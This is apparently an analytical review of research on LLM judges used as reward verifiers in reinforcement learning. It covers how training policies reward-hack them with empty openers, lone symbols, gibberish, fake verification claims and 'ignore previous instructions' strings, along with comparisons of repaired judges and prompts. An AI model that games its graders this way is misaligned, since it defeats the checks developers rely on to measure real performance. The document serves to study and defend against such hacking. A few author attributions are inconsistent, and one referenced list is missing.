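The judges in the table date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and none is current. Later tests cover newer open models but not the commercial successors of GPT-4o, Claude 4 and o1.

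*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) tested the same ten strings on two Qwen3 models, Llama-3.3-70B and a small Gemma 3 model. The judges marked at least one of them correct on 92% to 99% of GSM8K problems and 33% to 87% of AIME problems, depending on the model. These rates aren't comparable with the earlier averages, because they count a problem if any of the ten strings works. Qwen3-30B's rate on AIME was 82%, for example, but its average rate per string could be anywhere from 8% to 82%. The results do show that newer models still had the weakness.

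Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested still newer judges on 471 mathematics problems, using one string from each of fourteen kinds of empty or manipulative response. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted "Thought process:" on only 3.2% of the problems but accepted a single opening brace, "{", on 84.7%. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of the problems, the word "True" on 0.4%, and the other strings on none.

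Testing a judge only with well-known phrases can make it look safer than it is. Qwen3.6 would have looked nearly as safe as Qwen3.8 in a test that used only openers.

### Larger judges and the self-solving hypothesis

Among the Qwen2.5 models, which range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, larger judges are not consistently harder to fool. The 0.5B model has the lowest false-positive rate, but it is useless as a judge because it barely agrees with the human verdicts (kappa of 0.10). The rate rises sharply at 1.5B and 3B, falls at 7B and 14B, and rises again at 32B and 72B. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend mid-sized judges.

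One possible explanation is that judges of different sizes check answers in different ways. The smallest model compares the strings literally and rejects any answer that looks different from the reference. Models of 1.5B to 3B detect rough similarities in meaning, such as a shared unit or symbol, but can't check the details, so they output YES too often. Models of 7B to 14B can compare answers precisely. The largest models solve the question, then compare the reference answer with their own answer instead of the policy's.

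The explanation that the 1.5B to 3B models judge by rough similarity doesn't fit the test very well. A colon shares no unit, number or meaning with a reference answer of 30, so these models should reject it.

Under the self-solving hypothesis, the largest models may mark empty answers as correct because they solve the problem themselves and compare their own answer with the reference. If the judge's solution is correct, it will match the reference whatever the policy wrote. The idea came from Claude 4, which sometimes ignored its instructions and did this. The researchers rarely saw other models do it, and they offer the hypothesis as preliminary.

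Zhao and colleagues tested it by removing the question from the prompt, so the judge saw only the response and the reference answer and had nothing to solve. The average false-positive rates over the ten strings, in per cent, were:

| Dataset | Qwen2.5-72B, with question | Qwen2.5-72B, without | Qwen2.5-7B, with question | Qwen2.5-7B, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.6 | 0.0 | 12.8 | 0.7 |
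| MATH | 78.7 | 2.8 | 22.1 | 6.1 |
| AIME | 54.0 | 0.0 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Multi-subject RLVR | 51.4 | 4.9 | 9.0 | 0.2 |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3 | 50.1 | 15.2 | 2.3 |

The drop from 87.6% to 0.0% on GSM8K is what the hypothesis predicts. The NaturalReasoning result doesn't fit it, because the 72B judge still accepted half of the empty responses when it had no question to solve. Something else must cause those errors, and it may cause some of the other errors too.

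The rates on AIME are also hard to explain by self-solving. With the question in the prompt, Qwen2.5-72B accepted "Solution" as correct on 90.9% of AIME problems. It had to give its verdict immediately, without writing out any working, and it is unlikely to have solved that many competition problems that way.

A weaker version of the hypothesis, in which the judge only detects that the reference answer is plausible for the question, avoids this difficulty. Xu and colleagues found something similar in reward models, whose scores seemed to depend on whether the parts of the input agreed with each other. An empty response contradicts neither the question nor the reference answer, so a judge of this kind would treat the input as consistent. Removing the question would lower the rate here too, so the experiment can't distinguish a judge that solves the question from one that only checks for consistency.

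A better test would be to give the judge a wrong reference answer. If the judge solves the problem, it should get a different answer and reject the empty response, whereas if it only checks plausibility, it should still accept many wrong reference answers of the right general form. Zhao and colleagues did not run this test.

They recommend leaving the question out when judging mathematics but keeping it for other subjects, where a judge often needs it. For instance, whether "180" matches "3 hours" depends on whether the question asked for minutes.

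Later evidence makes even the advice for mathematics look unreliable. When Lyu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B without the question, it marked "Thought process:" as correct on 86% of their problems. In Zhao and colleagues' test, which also left out the question, the same model marked the phrase as correct on 12.1% of MATH problems and on none from GSM8K or AIME. The wording of the prompt is a more likely cause of this gap than the difference in problems, which was probably too small to explain it.

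Lyu and colleagues asked the judge whether an "extracted answer" was equivalent to the correct one, told it to reject nonsense, and allowed it to write up to 1,024 tokens. Nothing in their prompt seems to invite the judge to accept an opener. The false-positive rate evidently depends on both the model and the prompt, so a developer who changes either has to measure it again.

### Written reasoning and majority votes

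LLM judges are often more accurate when they write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and when the final verdict is the majority of several. Zhao and colleagues combined the two methods by having each judge explain its comparison step by step five times and taking the majority verdict. The table gives the average false-positive rate, in per cent, for an immediate verdict and for the majority of five reasoned verdicts.

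| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 79.1 → 77.9 | 85.6 → 42.5 | 82.0 → 7.9 |
| Llama-3-70B | 83.4 → 96.7 | 87.7 → 82.8 | 89.1 → 57.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.8 → 87.6 | 22.1 → 51.6 | 3.9 → 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.6 → 95.5 | 78.7 → 81.0 | 54.0 → 38.1 |

The change was worst for Qwen2.5-7B, one of the mid-sized judges that looked like a good compromise. Its rate rose from 12.8% to 87.6% on GSM8K, and from 12.6% to 40.4% on average over all five datasets. Reasoning helped some other judges, especially outside mathematics. For example, Qwen2.5-72B's rate fell from 51.4% to 5.3% on Multi-subject RLVR.

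Zhao and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the model and the subject, but the rates after reasoning show a clearer pattern. All four judges accepted the most empty responses on GSM8K, fewer on MATH and the fewest on AIME, and within each family the larger judge accepted more than the smaller one on every mathematics set. We would expect this order if the judges were solving the problems themselves, since school problems are easier than competition problems and larger models solve more of both. A judge that works out a GSM8K answer and finds that it matches the reference can easily mark the response as correct, even though the answer came from the judge and not the response.

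The immediate verdicts don't show this pattern. Llama-3-70B accepted slightly more empty responses on AIME than on GSM8K, although AIME is far harder. Self-solving therefore seems a good explanation for judges that reason first, but Zhao and colleagues proposed it for immediate verdicts, where it seems doubtful.

Voting can't correct an error that most of the verdicts share. If a judge accepts an empty response with probability *p* each time, independently, the chance that at least three of five verdicts accept it is

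$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} p^k (1-p)^{5-k}$$

Voting turns a 0.3 probability of a correct judgment into 0.16, but 0.7 into 0.84 and 0.9 into 0.99. It therefore helps on problems the judge usually gets right and makes the judge less accurate on the others. Because the researchers introduced reasoning and voting at the same time, their results don't show how much each contributed.

### Master-RM

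To fix this, Zhao and colleagues propose training the judge on examples of empty responses. They started from an existing dataset of 160,000 examples, each with a question, a reference answer, a model's response and a verdict. They had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step solutions to 20,000 of the questions, then kept only the first sentence of each and labelled it NO.

One of these sentences is "To solve the question, we start by understanding the relationship between multiples and factors." Unlike a generic opener, it mentions the question's topic, but it also contains no solution work. None of the ten test strings appeared in the training data.

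They trained two Qwen2.5 models on the combined 180,000 examples to predict the verdict, producing Master-RM-7B and Master-RM-32B. The rates below are averages over all ten strings and five datasets. VerifyBench-Hard is a harder version of VerifyBench. All figures are percentages.

| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest false-positive rate | VerifyBench accuracy | VerifyBench-Hard accuracy |
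|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 12.6 | 31.0 | 89.05 | 80.20 |
| Trained on the 160,000 examples | 1.1 | 11.5 | 95.00 | 82.50 |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1 | 2.9 | 94.45 | 84.40 |
| Master-RM-32B | 0.8 | 5.4 | 95.15 | 86.80 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 | 94.15 | 84.30 |

The judges' accuracy hardly suffered from the addition of so many negative examples, which could have made them reject too many answers. Master-RM-7B lost about half a point on VerifyBench and gained almost two on the harder version. Its kappa with the human verdicts was 0.90, the same as GPT-4o's. On the three mathematics sets, both Master-RMs had a false-positive rate of 0.0% for every string. Nearly all the remaining errors were on NaturalReasoning, where the larger model did worse than the smaller one (3.6% against 0.7%).

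Multi-sub RM, the model in the table's second row, comes from earlier work and was trained only on the original 160,000 examples. It had already brought the average down from 12.6% to 1.1%. Some of that drop may come from its prompt, which differs from the one used for general-purpose judges, but ordinary training on verdicts probably accounts for most of it. Training on the 20,000 first sentences removed most of what remained, mainly on NaturalReasoning, where the earlier model had accepted "Thought process:" 10.9% of the time.

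Qwen2.5-72B, the same model that rewarded the openers in the collapsed run, labeled those 160,000 examples. The student models trained on its labels were much less vulnerable to the openers, probably because the labeled responses were ordinary attempts, which Qwen2.5-72B mostly judged correctly.

The first sentences cover only the beginnings of solutions. Phrases from the end of a solution, such as a claim to have checked the result, might also fool a judge. Zhao and colleagues leave those for future work.

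### What fixed strings can tell about training

Zhao and colleagues measured Master-RM's low false positive rates on ten fixed strings. Their study began with a failure in training, but they did not train a policy against Master-RM to test whether it prevents that failure.

Testing a judge with a few fixed strings can also miss other strings that fool it. Li and colleagues confirmed that Master-RM almost always rejects the original ten. They then tried a larger pool of strings that an automated search had found against other judges, and at least one fooled Master-RM on about 2% of AIME problems and 10% of MATH problems. The rate for any single string must be lower.

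Whether a policy exploits a weakness also depends on how often it writes the right string to begin with. Lyu and colleagues combine the two in a measure they call exposure, the number of rewarded responses of one kind to expect in each training step:

$$\text{exposure} = N \cdot \hat p \cdot \text{FPR}$$

Here *N* is the number of responses per step, *p̂* is the share of the policy's responses of this kind, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for them. A judge that always accepts "Thought process:" is not an immediate problem if the policy never writes it.

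Before training, only 19 of 174,760 responses from their policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, were any of the fourteen kinds of empty answer. Without preparation, the policy exploited no judge within 300 training steps, so Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned it on its own correct answers, replacing some with empty strings.

Two runs used Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, with 2% of the answers replaced by "{" and 1% by "Thought process:". The judge accepted "Thought process:" 86% of the time and "{" 69% of the time. But the policy wrote "{" about four times as often, so "{" was accepted about three times as often overall. In both runs the policy exploited "{" first, by step 40. By step 300, "Thought process:" had replaced it.

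The opener displaced the brace because GRPO compares each response's reward with the group average. Once most responses in a group are braces, that average approaches 0.69, so another brace gains nothing on average, while an opener that the judge accepts 86% of the time still has an expected reward above the group average. The policy ended up with the same phrase as Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run.

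That run collapsed without planted examples, and nobody has explained why the two studies differ in this respect. Zhao and colleagues' policy was larger and had no instruction tuning, so it may have written bare openers more often from the start, but they don't report how often.

Exposure roughly indicates what Master-RM's false-positive rates would mean in training. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, with 256 responses per step, the policy never exploited a string with an exposure below 1.92. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, even a policy that wrote nothing but openers would have an exposure of 0.26. If the judge accepted a newly found string on 10% of problems, the policy would have to write it in 7.5% of its responses to reach 1.92. This threshold comes from one small policy and runs of 300 steps, and in a longer run exploitation might begin at a lower exposure.

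## A more accurate verifier that failed during training

The judge in Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run was a general-purpose model with no special training in comparing answers. Such training does not always prevent collapse. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small verifier to judge stored answers more accurately, but a policy trained against it learned to answer with a single bracket or a long string of random characters.

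They wanted a model to recover the correct answers that rules reject. Their reported 14% average rejection rate for rules seems to describe only the simplest of their three rule-based verifiers, which mostly compares strings. On responses from a strong reasoning model, its recall (the share of correct responses it accepts) averaged 86% over four datasets. The other two can interpret mathematical notation, and their recall averaged 92% and 93%. All three had precision (the share of accepted responses that are correct) of about 99% or more.

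Even the better rules miss some correct answers. One problem asks for the number of points where the diagonals of an *n*-sided polygon cross. The reference answer is the binomial coefficient "*n* choose 4", and the rules rejected the equivalent *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)/24. The rules rejected more correct answers from strong reasoning models than from weaker ones, partly because strong models solve more of the problems with complicated answers.

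*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that a strong model-based verifier becomes very important in training when the answers are hard to check. It mattered less on DeepScaleR, the dataset in Huang and colleagues' main experiment, probably because many of its answers are plain numbers from competition problems.

### Adding a model behind the rules

Huang and colleagues combined rules and a model in a hybrid verifier. If *f<sub>R</sub>* is the rules' false-positive rate and *f<sub>M</sub>* is the model's rate on the wrong responses that the rules pass on to it, the hybrid's rate is

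$$f_{\text{hybrid}} = f_R + (1 - f_R)\,f_M$$

The first term is the same as for rules alone, so every false positive the hybrid adds comes from the model. For an answer such as "{", the first term is zero because no rule equates a bracket with 30, so the hybrid accepts the bracket exactly as often as the model does. The rules keep the model from rejecting easy correct answers, but they don't protect against a policy that writes empty ones.

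The first hybrid used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that writes a chain of reasoning before its verdict. On its own, the model accepted only 78% of the correct responses to MATH problems, while the hybrid accepted 97.6%. On Skywork-OR1, a harder dataset, hybrids with general-purpose models had a precision of 95% to 98%, although Huang and colleagues write that their hybrids kept precision above 98%. When the rules rejected a Skywork-OR1 response and the 1.5B model then accepted it, the response was correct only 52% of the time.

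They then fine-tuned this model to judge better. A 32B model wrote eight responses to each of 1,000 DeepScaleR problems, and GPT-4o judged them. The 1.5B model wrote verdicts on the same responses, with reasoning, and the researchers kept the ones that agreed with GPT-4o's, about 20,000 in all, as training examples. The responses came from a strong model that was trying to solve the problems, so few if any would have been empty.

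On the responses that the rules had rejected, fine-tuning raised the model's precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. A rough calculation suggests that precision rose because the model accepted more correct answers, and that it did not get better at rejecting wrong ones. Random guessing had a precision of 0.17 on these responses, so about 170 in every 1,000 were correct. Before fine-tuning, the model would have accepted about 83 of those 170 and 39 of the 830 wrong ones. Afterwards, it would have accepted about 105 correct ones and the same number of wrong ones.

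### The training runs

The policy, Qwen2.5-7B without instruction tuning, was trained with GRPO. Each batch had 1,024 problems with eight responses each. The KL penalty was zero, so training did not penalise the policy for drifting away from ordinary text. The table shows accuracy in per cent after training on each of three datasets. For the first two, accuracy is averaged over six mathematics benchmarks. For the third, a set of science questions, it is measured on GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level questions.

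| Verifier | DeepScaleR | Skywork-OR1 | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Rules only | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rules and the untrained 1.5B model | 57.3 | | |
| Rules and the fine-tuned 1.5B model | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |
| Rules and General-Verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |

On DeepScaleR, the untrained verifier added 2.3 points to the rule-based score, while the more accurate fine-tuned verifier added only 0.6. The 55.6 overstates how well that run ended, because the mathematics figures come from each run's best checkpoint. Near iteration 450, the fine-tuned verifier's reward rose sharply, but the oracle reward from GPT-4o did not. The oracle reward then fell steeply, and the policy's benchmark accuracy collapsed.

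The same verifier also failed on the other two datasets, so chance is an unlikely explanation. On Skywork-OR1, its reward diverged from the oracle's at step 400, and the best checkpoint scored 3.2 points lower than with rules alone. On the science questions, the two rewards diverged after about 200 steps, and the gap grew to about 0.2. After training, that policy answered one fewer question correctly than before.

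Most of the hacked outputs were either a single symbol or a long stretch of gibberish. For the problem 1/10 + 2/20 + 3/30, which equals 0.3, the policy answered with an opening bracket. In its reasoning, the verifier described this as a set containing only 0.3, a value it took from the reference answer, and concluded that the set was equivalent to the number. In another case, the reference answer was 2039191 and the policy answered with a long random string. The verifier copied out the string in its reasoning, stopped before comparing the answers, and judged them equivalent.

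Li and colleagues write that a real policy would never sample the highly improbable strings that gradient searches find. The gibberish in these runs suggests that "never" is too strong. But a policy can learn to write gibberish without finding one particular string if the verifier accepts many different gibberish strings.

### Thirteen kinds of fake answer

Huang and colleagues tested a range of verifiers on 471 DeepScaleR problems to see how common the weakness was. They wrote thirteen kinds of fake answer, including lone symbols, random strings of 1,000 characters, HTML comments, commands to ignore previous instructions, and claims to have checked the answer. For each problem, they randomly picked one of each kind. None of the fake answers contains a solution, so the percentages below are false-positive rates. The "assurance" column covers sentences in which an AI assistant claims to know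 that the answer is correct, and the "explanation" column covers claims to have verified it.

| Verifier | Symbol | Gibberish | Assurance | Explanation | Average of all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.3 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 7.6 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29.7 | 9.8 | 30.2 | 61.6 | 22.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.4 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 18.9 | 5.1 | 4.5 | 37.8 | 12.0 |
| Untrained 1.5B model | 23.6 | 20.8 | 21.7 | 25.5 | 12.3 |
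| Fine-tuned 1.5B model | 29.5 | 10.6 | 35.0 | 27.6 | 18.8 |
| General-Verifier | 5.9 | 18.1 | 22.1 | 28.5 | 7.7 |
| xVerify-0.5B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| xVerify-3B | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.4 |

Qwen2.5-72B accepted 1.2% of fake answers on average and 10.0% at worst, on text that imitates a system message. This doesn't fit well with Huang and colleagues' conclusion that all the generative verifiers are highly vulnerable. Specialising in mathematics seems to weaken a verifier more than being small does. The mathematical 72B model accepted ten times as many fake answers as the general 72B model, and over three times as many as the general 7B model.

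Each column in the table gives an average, so a low rate may include a string that often works. Lyu and colleagues used a prompt much like one of Huang and colleagues' and found that their Qwen2.5-7B judge accepted "{" 69% of the time, but the model's rate for symbols in the table is only 8.3%. Both figures could be right if "{" was one of several symbols and the others rarely worked.

### Whether discriminative verifiers are safer

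The two xVerify models, which give a verdict without written reasoning, accepted almost nothing. Huang and colleagues offer two reasons why such discriminative verifiers do better. First, a misleading answer can influence the text that a generative verifier writes before it decides, whereas a discriminative verifier writes no such text. Second, training a model only to separate correct from incorrect answers should teach it to ignore irrelevant features, while training it to write whole explanations gives it more opportunity to pick up on style.

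The example of the bracket that became a set supports the first reason, because the mistake happened in the written reasoning. Zhao and colleagues' finding that Qwen2.5-7B accepted far more empty responses when it reasoned first also supports it. But leaving out the reasoning is not enough to stop a judge from accepting empty responses. Most of the judges that accepted them in that study gave an immediate verdict and so count as discriminative.

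Training on verdicts seems to matter more. Multi-sub RM, which learned from verdicts on ordinary attempts without reasoning, accepted far fewer empty responses than the model it started from. Huang and colleagues also trained their verifier on ordinary attempts, but with reasoning, and it accepted fake answers more often on average after training. This fits the second reason, although the two studies used different models, prompts and amounts of data.

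Huang and colleagues also trained a policy using xVerify-3B after the rule-based checks. AIME accuracy in this table is a percentage averaged over 32 attempts per problem.

| Step | Training reward | Oracle reward | Gap | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.4326 | 0.4315 | 0.0011 | 6.9 |
| 250 | 0.5083 | 0.5047 | 0.0036 | 15.2 |
| 400 | 0.5551 | 0.5516 | 0.0035 | 16.2 |
| 450 | 0.5244 | 0.5232 | 0.0012 | 19.3 |
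| 550 | 0.5555 | 0.5527 | 0.0029 | 21.7 |

The gap stayed under 0.004 throughout and did not grow, and AIME accuracy was highest at the end. Huang and colleagues take this as direct support for preferring discriminative verifiers in training.

One successful run with xVerify is weak support for such general advice, because most of the runs with generative verifiers succeeded too. Of those seven runs, only the three with the fine-tuned 1.5B model ended in reward hacking. General-Verifier is also generative and fine-tuned, and it produced the best policy on both Skywork-OR1 and the science questions, with no sign of hacking. The xVerify run might well have succeeded even if discriminative verifiers had no advantage. It also continued for only 100 steps past the point where the fine-tuned 1.5B model had failed on the same dataset.

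xVerify-3B differs from the failed verifier in more than its output. It has twice as many parameters, and its training data were different. *xVerify* (2025) describes a collection of long responses by reasoning models to difficult questions, which GPT-4o and human annotators labelled over several rounds. To isolate the effect of written reasoning, researchers would have to train two verifiers from the same model on the same labels, one with reasoning and one without, and run a policy against each several times. At about three days on 32 large GPUs per run, this would be expensive but not out of reach.

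xVerify-3B was also more accurate than the failed verifier on the responses that the rules rejected, with a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.78. General-Verifier reached 0.90 and 0.86. So the two most accurate verifiers in the study both held up in training, and the failure of the fine-tuned model doesn't mean that accuracy makes a verifier easier to hack. It means that a modest gain in accuracy can come with a new weakness that the accuracy test doesn't detect.

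An experiment outside mathematics also suggests that a stronger general-purpose model helps. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the verifier checks medical and scientific responses against lists of criteria. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the reward rose sharply, while scores from a panel of reference models improved much less and levelled off. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel on 92% of judgments before training, compared with 76% to 82% for GPT-4o-mini, and the reward it gave stayed close to the panel's scores. It still made errors that a policy could exploit. The panel rejected 15% to 28% of the criteria that GPT-OSS-120B newly marked as met during training.

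### GPT-4o as the oracle

The oracle in Huang and colleagues' study is itself an LLM judge, so the small gap in the xVerify run shows agreement with GPT-4o and not necessarily correctness. The gap is also a net figure:

$$\text{gap} = \text{share wrongly accepted} - \text{share wrongly rejected}$$

Here "wrongly" means in disagreement with the oracle, GPT-4o. If the verifier wrongly accepted 2% of responses and wrongly rejected another 2%, the gap would be zero.

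GPT-4o's verdicts on 1,000 responses agreed closely with those of two human annotators (Cohen's kappa of 0.93). Those responses were ordinary attempts, though, and Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4o also accepts some empty responses. If a policy found a string that both the verifier and GPT-4o wrongly accepted, the two rewards would rise together and the gap between them would stay small.

That probably didn't happen in the xVerify run, because AIME accuracy tripled and a rule-based script grades the AIME answers. In the hacked runs, the oracle reward fell, so GPT-4o must have rejected many of the brackets and random strings. The fine-tuned verifier had been trained on GPT-4o's verdicts but still disagreed with it, so training a verifier on a judge's labels doesn't guarantee a small gap between the two either.

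A more direct solution is to choose tasks in which a program can compute the true reward. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) does this with policies written as executable rules. It trains a 4B model against deliberately weakened verifiers while the exact verifier scores every response. This removes doubt about the oracle, but it only works for tasks that can be written as code.

### Why the untrained verifier survived

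The untrained 1.5B model accepted nearly a quarter of the lone symbols and a fifth of the gibberish, but the policy that trained against it never exploited either. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies were not strong enough to exploit its weaknesses. This explanation is hard to accept, because the runs with the untrained and fine-tuned verifiers started from the same policy, and writing a bracket takes no mathematical ability.

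Differences in the prompts may partly explain why the fine-tuned verifier failed. In the code that Huang and colleagues released, the fine-tuned verifier's prompt includes the question, while the untrained verifier's prompt omits it and adds an instruction to reject nonsensical answers, such as a random string. So the fine-tuned verifier was never told to reject the kind of answer that the policy learned to write. Zhao and colleagues also found that removing the question sharply reduces false positives, so the prompt could have caused some of the damage that seems to come from fine-tuning.

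GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the group average, which may matter too. If the policy solves a problem in half of its attempts, a symbol that the verifier accepts 24% of the time earns less than the group average. It earns more only on problems that the policy rarely solves. This would explain why the untrained verifier was safe, but not why the fine-tuned one failed, since it accepted only 29.5% of symbols. The policy abandoned real attempts altogether, so it had probably found a symbol or a kind of gibberish that worked much more often than the average for its category. Huang and colleagues don't report rates for individual symbols, so the bracket may have worked far better against the fine-tuned verifier than against the untrained one.

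Chance could also have played a part, since there was only one run with the untrained verifier, and the policy may never have written a string that worked well. A longer or second run might have ended differently. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes an unresolved disagreement about how much reward hacking is inherited from the starting model and how much training amplifies it.

### Two results for Qwen2.5-72B

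Qwen2.5-72B was among the most reliable verifiers in Huang and colleagues' test of thirteen kinds of fake answer, but in Zhao and colleagues' study it accepted 66.8% of empty responses. The choice of strings explains little of this difference. Huang and colleagues included no reasoning openers, but both studies included a comma, which Zhao and colleagues' judge accepted on 77.3% of MATH problems. Huang and colleagues' judge accepted only 0.4% of symbols, or two out of 471. Even if both were commas, and only one symbol in ten was a comma, it would have accepted about 4% of commas.

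The prompts differed in several ways.

| | Zhao and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Question in the prompt | yes | no, for untrained verifiers |
| What the judge compares with the reference | the whole response, labelled as a solution process | an extracted answer |
| Nonsense | reject if unclear, incomplete or ambiguous | reject if nonsensical, such as a random string |
| Output | YES or NO, with no explanation | usually reasoning, then 1 or 0 in a box |

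Huang and colleagues describe the prompt without the question for their smaller untrained verifiers, and presumably used it for the 72B model as well.

Zhao and colleagues' other experiments help separate these differences because they varied the reasoning and the question while keeping the model the same. The following are Qwen2.5-72B's percentage false-positive rates for a single comma.

| Prompt | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
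|---|---|---|---|
| With question, immediate verdict | 86.6 | 77.3 | 46.2 |
| With question, majority of five reasoned verdicts | 96.1 | 83.8 | 44.6 |
| Without question, immediate verdict | 0.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |

Reasoning hardly changed the rates, and made them slightly worse on GSM8K and MATH. Removing the question lowered them to roughly the level that Huang and colleagues measured. The missing question is therefore the most likely reason for the disagreement, and is enough to explain nearly all of it.

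Removing the question does not protect every model, however. Lyu and colleagues' Qwen2.5-7B judge usually accepted "Thought process:" even without the question. Huang and colleagues did not try that phrase on the 72B model, but Zhao and colleagues did, and the judge accepted it on 1.8% of MATH problems without the question and on 87.8% with it. Leaving out the question might therefore have prevented the collapse of their training run, but neither study trained a policy against the 72B model without the question.

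## Searching for a judge's weak words and retraining it

Zhao and colleagues, like Huang and colleagues, learned which responses fooled their judges only after training runs had failed. In December 2025, Li and colleagues introduced AdvJudge-Zero, a method that searches for such responses before training starts, then fine-tunes the judge to reject them. In a 2026 revision of their paper, they also test a repaired judge in training, which Zhao and colleagues had not done with Master-RM.

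### Phrases that a model is likely to write

Most judges in the study answer YES or NO without writing any reasoning. The judge gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and outputs the word with the highest one. The verdict therefore depends on the gap

$$F = z_{\text{NO}} - z_{\text{YES}}$$

and a phrase fools the judge if it pushes *F* below zero on a response that deserves a NO.

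The search needs no list of known phrases because it takes candidates from the judge's own next-word predictions. The researchers give the judge a question without the reference answer and have it generate likely beginnings of a solution, each at most a few words long. They then submit each candidate as a complete response and keep those the judge accepts.

A phrase matters for training only if the policy sometimes writes it. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. If the model assigns probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p<sub>n</sub>* to the *n* tokens of a phrase, its perplexity is

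$$\text{PPL} = (p_1\, p_2 \cdots p_n)^{-1/n}$$

and the probability of the whole phrase is PPL<sup>−*n*</sup>. For each question, Li and colleagues compared the least surprising phrase from their search with the least surprising string from a gradient search. Their phrases had perplexities between 1 and 100, and the gradient-made strings between a million and a hundred million. At a perplexity of 100, a three-token phrase would turn up about once in a million attempts, which is often enough to matter in a large run. At a perplexity of a million, it would turn up once in 10<sup>18</sup>. A typical phrase from the search is rarer than these figures suggest, since the comparison used only the likeliest one for each question.

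The judge's predictions can also be a poor stand-in for the policy's. When the researchers searched the predictions of Omni-Judge, a Llama-based model that specialises in grading mathematics, they mostly found plausible answers. Of the 526 candidates it accepted, 491 contained the reference answer to one of the test problems, and the other 35 were each accepted on only one problem. Yet Omni-Judge wrongly accepted phrases proposed by general-purpose Llama models on 99% of problems. A developer should therefore search with a model that resembles the policy.

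Li and colleagues suggest that so many unrelated phrases work because they all push the judge's internal state in a similar direction, away from NO. Their evidence is thin. They analysed only phrases that had changed a verdict, which must have moved the state that way to some extent. The average shift was also nearly perpendicular to the direction that separates YES from NO, with an absolute cosine of at most 0.18.

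### Phrases alone and phrases after a wrong answer

The highest false-positive rates come from a test in which the phrase replaces the whole response. Across six general-purpose judges and four datasets, the rate exceeded 90% for 22 of the 24 judge-dataset pairs. The rates are this high partly because the pools of phrases are large and a problem counts if any phrase in the pool fools the judge on it. For Llama-3.3-70B on MATH, the top-ranked phrase worked on 32.7% of the problems, the top ten together on 61.5%, and all 936 on 99.85%.

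A policy can't try 936 phrases on each problem and keep the one that works, so the success rate of a single phrase matters more for training. The paper contradicts itself on this rate. In one passage, the strongest phrases fool the judge on about 60% of problems, but in another, a tenth of all phrases fool it on more than 80%. The higher figure is more plausible because, in a separate test, one ordinary conversational word fooled Qwen3-30B on 85% of MATH problems.

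A more realistic test gave each judge a wrong answer borrowed from another problem, with a phrase added at the end. Acceptance rates fell to 58.1% for Omni-Judge and 27.5% for Llama-3.2-3B. They were at most 23% for the Qwen-based judges and 8% for the Gemma-based one, and Master-RM accepted none of the answers. Without the added phrase, the judges accepted at most 2% of the wrong answers.

Gupta and Joshi present the first set of rates as an upper bound and the second as realistic. That is fair for a policy that still tries to solve the problem, although the second test also counts a problem if any of several hundred phrases works. But during training the policy can leave out the solution, and the first test matches that case more closely.

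### Ten runs against the same judge

In the training experiment, Li and colleagues trained a very small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, with Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge. Each run applied GRPO to 500 MATH problems for 500 steps, with 16 responses per step, or 8,000 in total. They repeated the run ten times, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run. They then did the same with GSM8K problems.

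They counted a run as collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong responses, or 2.5% of the total. By this definition, five of the ten MATH runs and three of the ten GSM8K runs collapsed. The definition doesn't measure whether true performance fell, and some of these runs look healthier than "collapsed" suggests. The GSM8K runs had the following numbers of false positives, in ascending order.

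In the runs with 236 and 275 false positives, about 80% of the accepted responses were correct. The exploit took over only in the last run, where the policy ended up writing nothing. The MATH runs seem to have been similarly uneven. Their mean of 655, median of 168 and standard deviation of 1,286 imply that a single run produced roughly 4,300 of the 6,550 false positives.

Empty responses made up 88% of the false positives. Gupta and Joshi list this figure beside the MATH result, but it pools both datasets, and the two extreme runs produced about three quarters of the total. They also say that empty responses took over within about 170 steps, but this describes only one run, which the paper uses as an illustration.

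In that run, the judge's rewards may not explain why the policy ended up writing only empty responses. The policy wrote coherent solutions until step 149, then gibberish, and from about step 170 only empty responses. According to the paper, the judge approved these. But if the policy kept writing them until step 500, it wrote about 5,300, and the judge accepted only 200, or 4%. Perhaps unstable training led the policy to empty responses, and it kept writing them because GRPO has no signal when the judge rejects every response in a group. In the GSM8K run with 5,629 false positives, however, the judge clearly kept rewarding the empty responses.

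### What the differences between seeds mean

The judge had the same flaw in all ten runs, so the difference between 25 and 5,629 false positives must come from chance. To learn the exploit, the policy has to write an accepted empty response while its real attempts are failing, and write it often enough for the updates to reinforce it. A small early difference can therefore determine how the whole run turns out.

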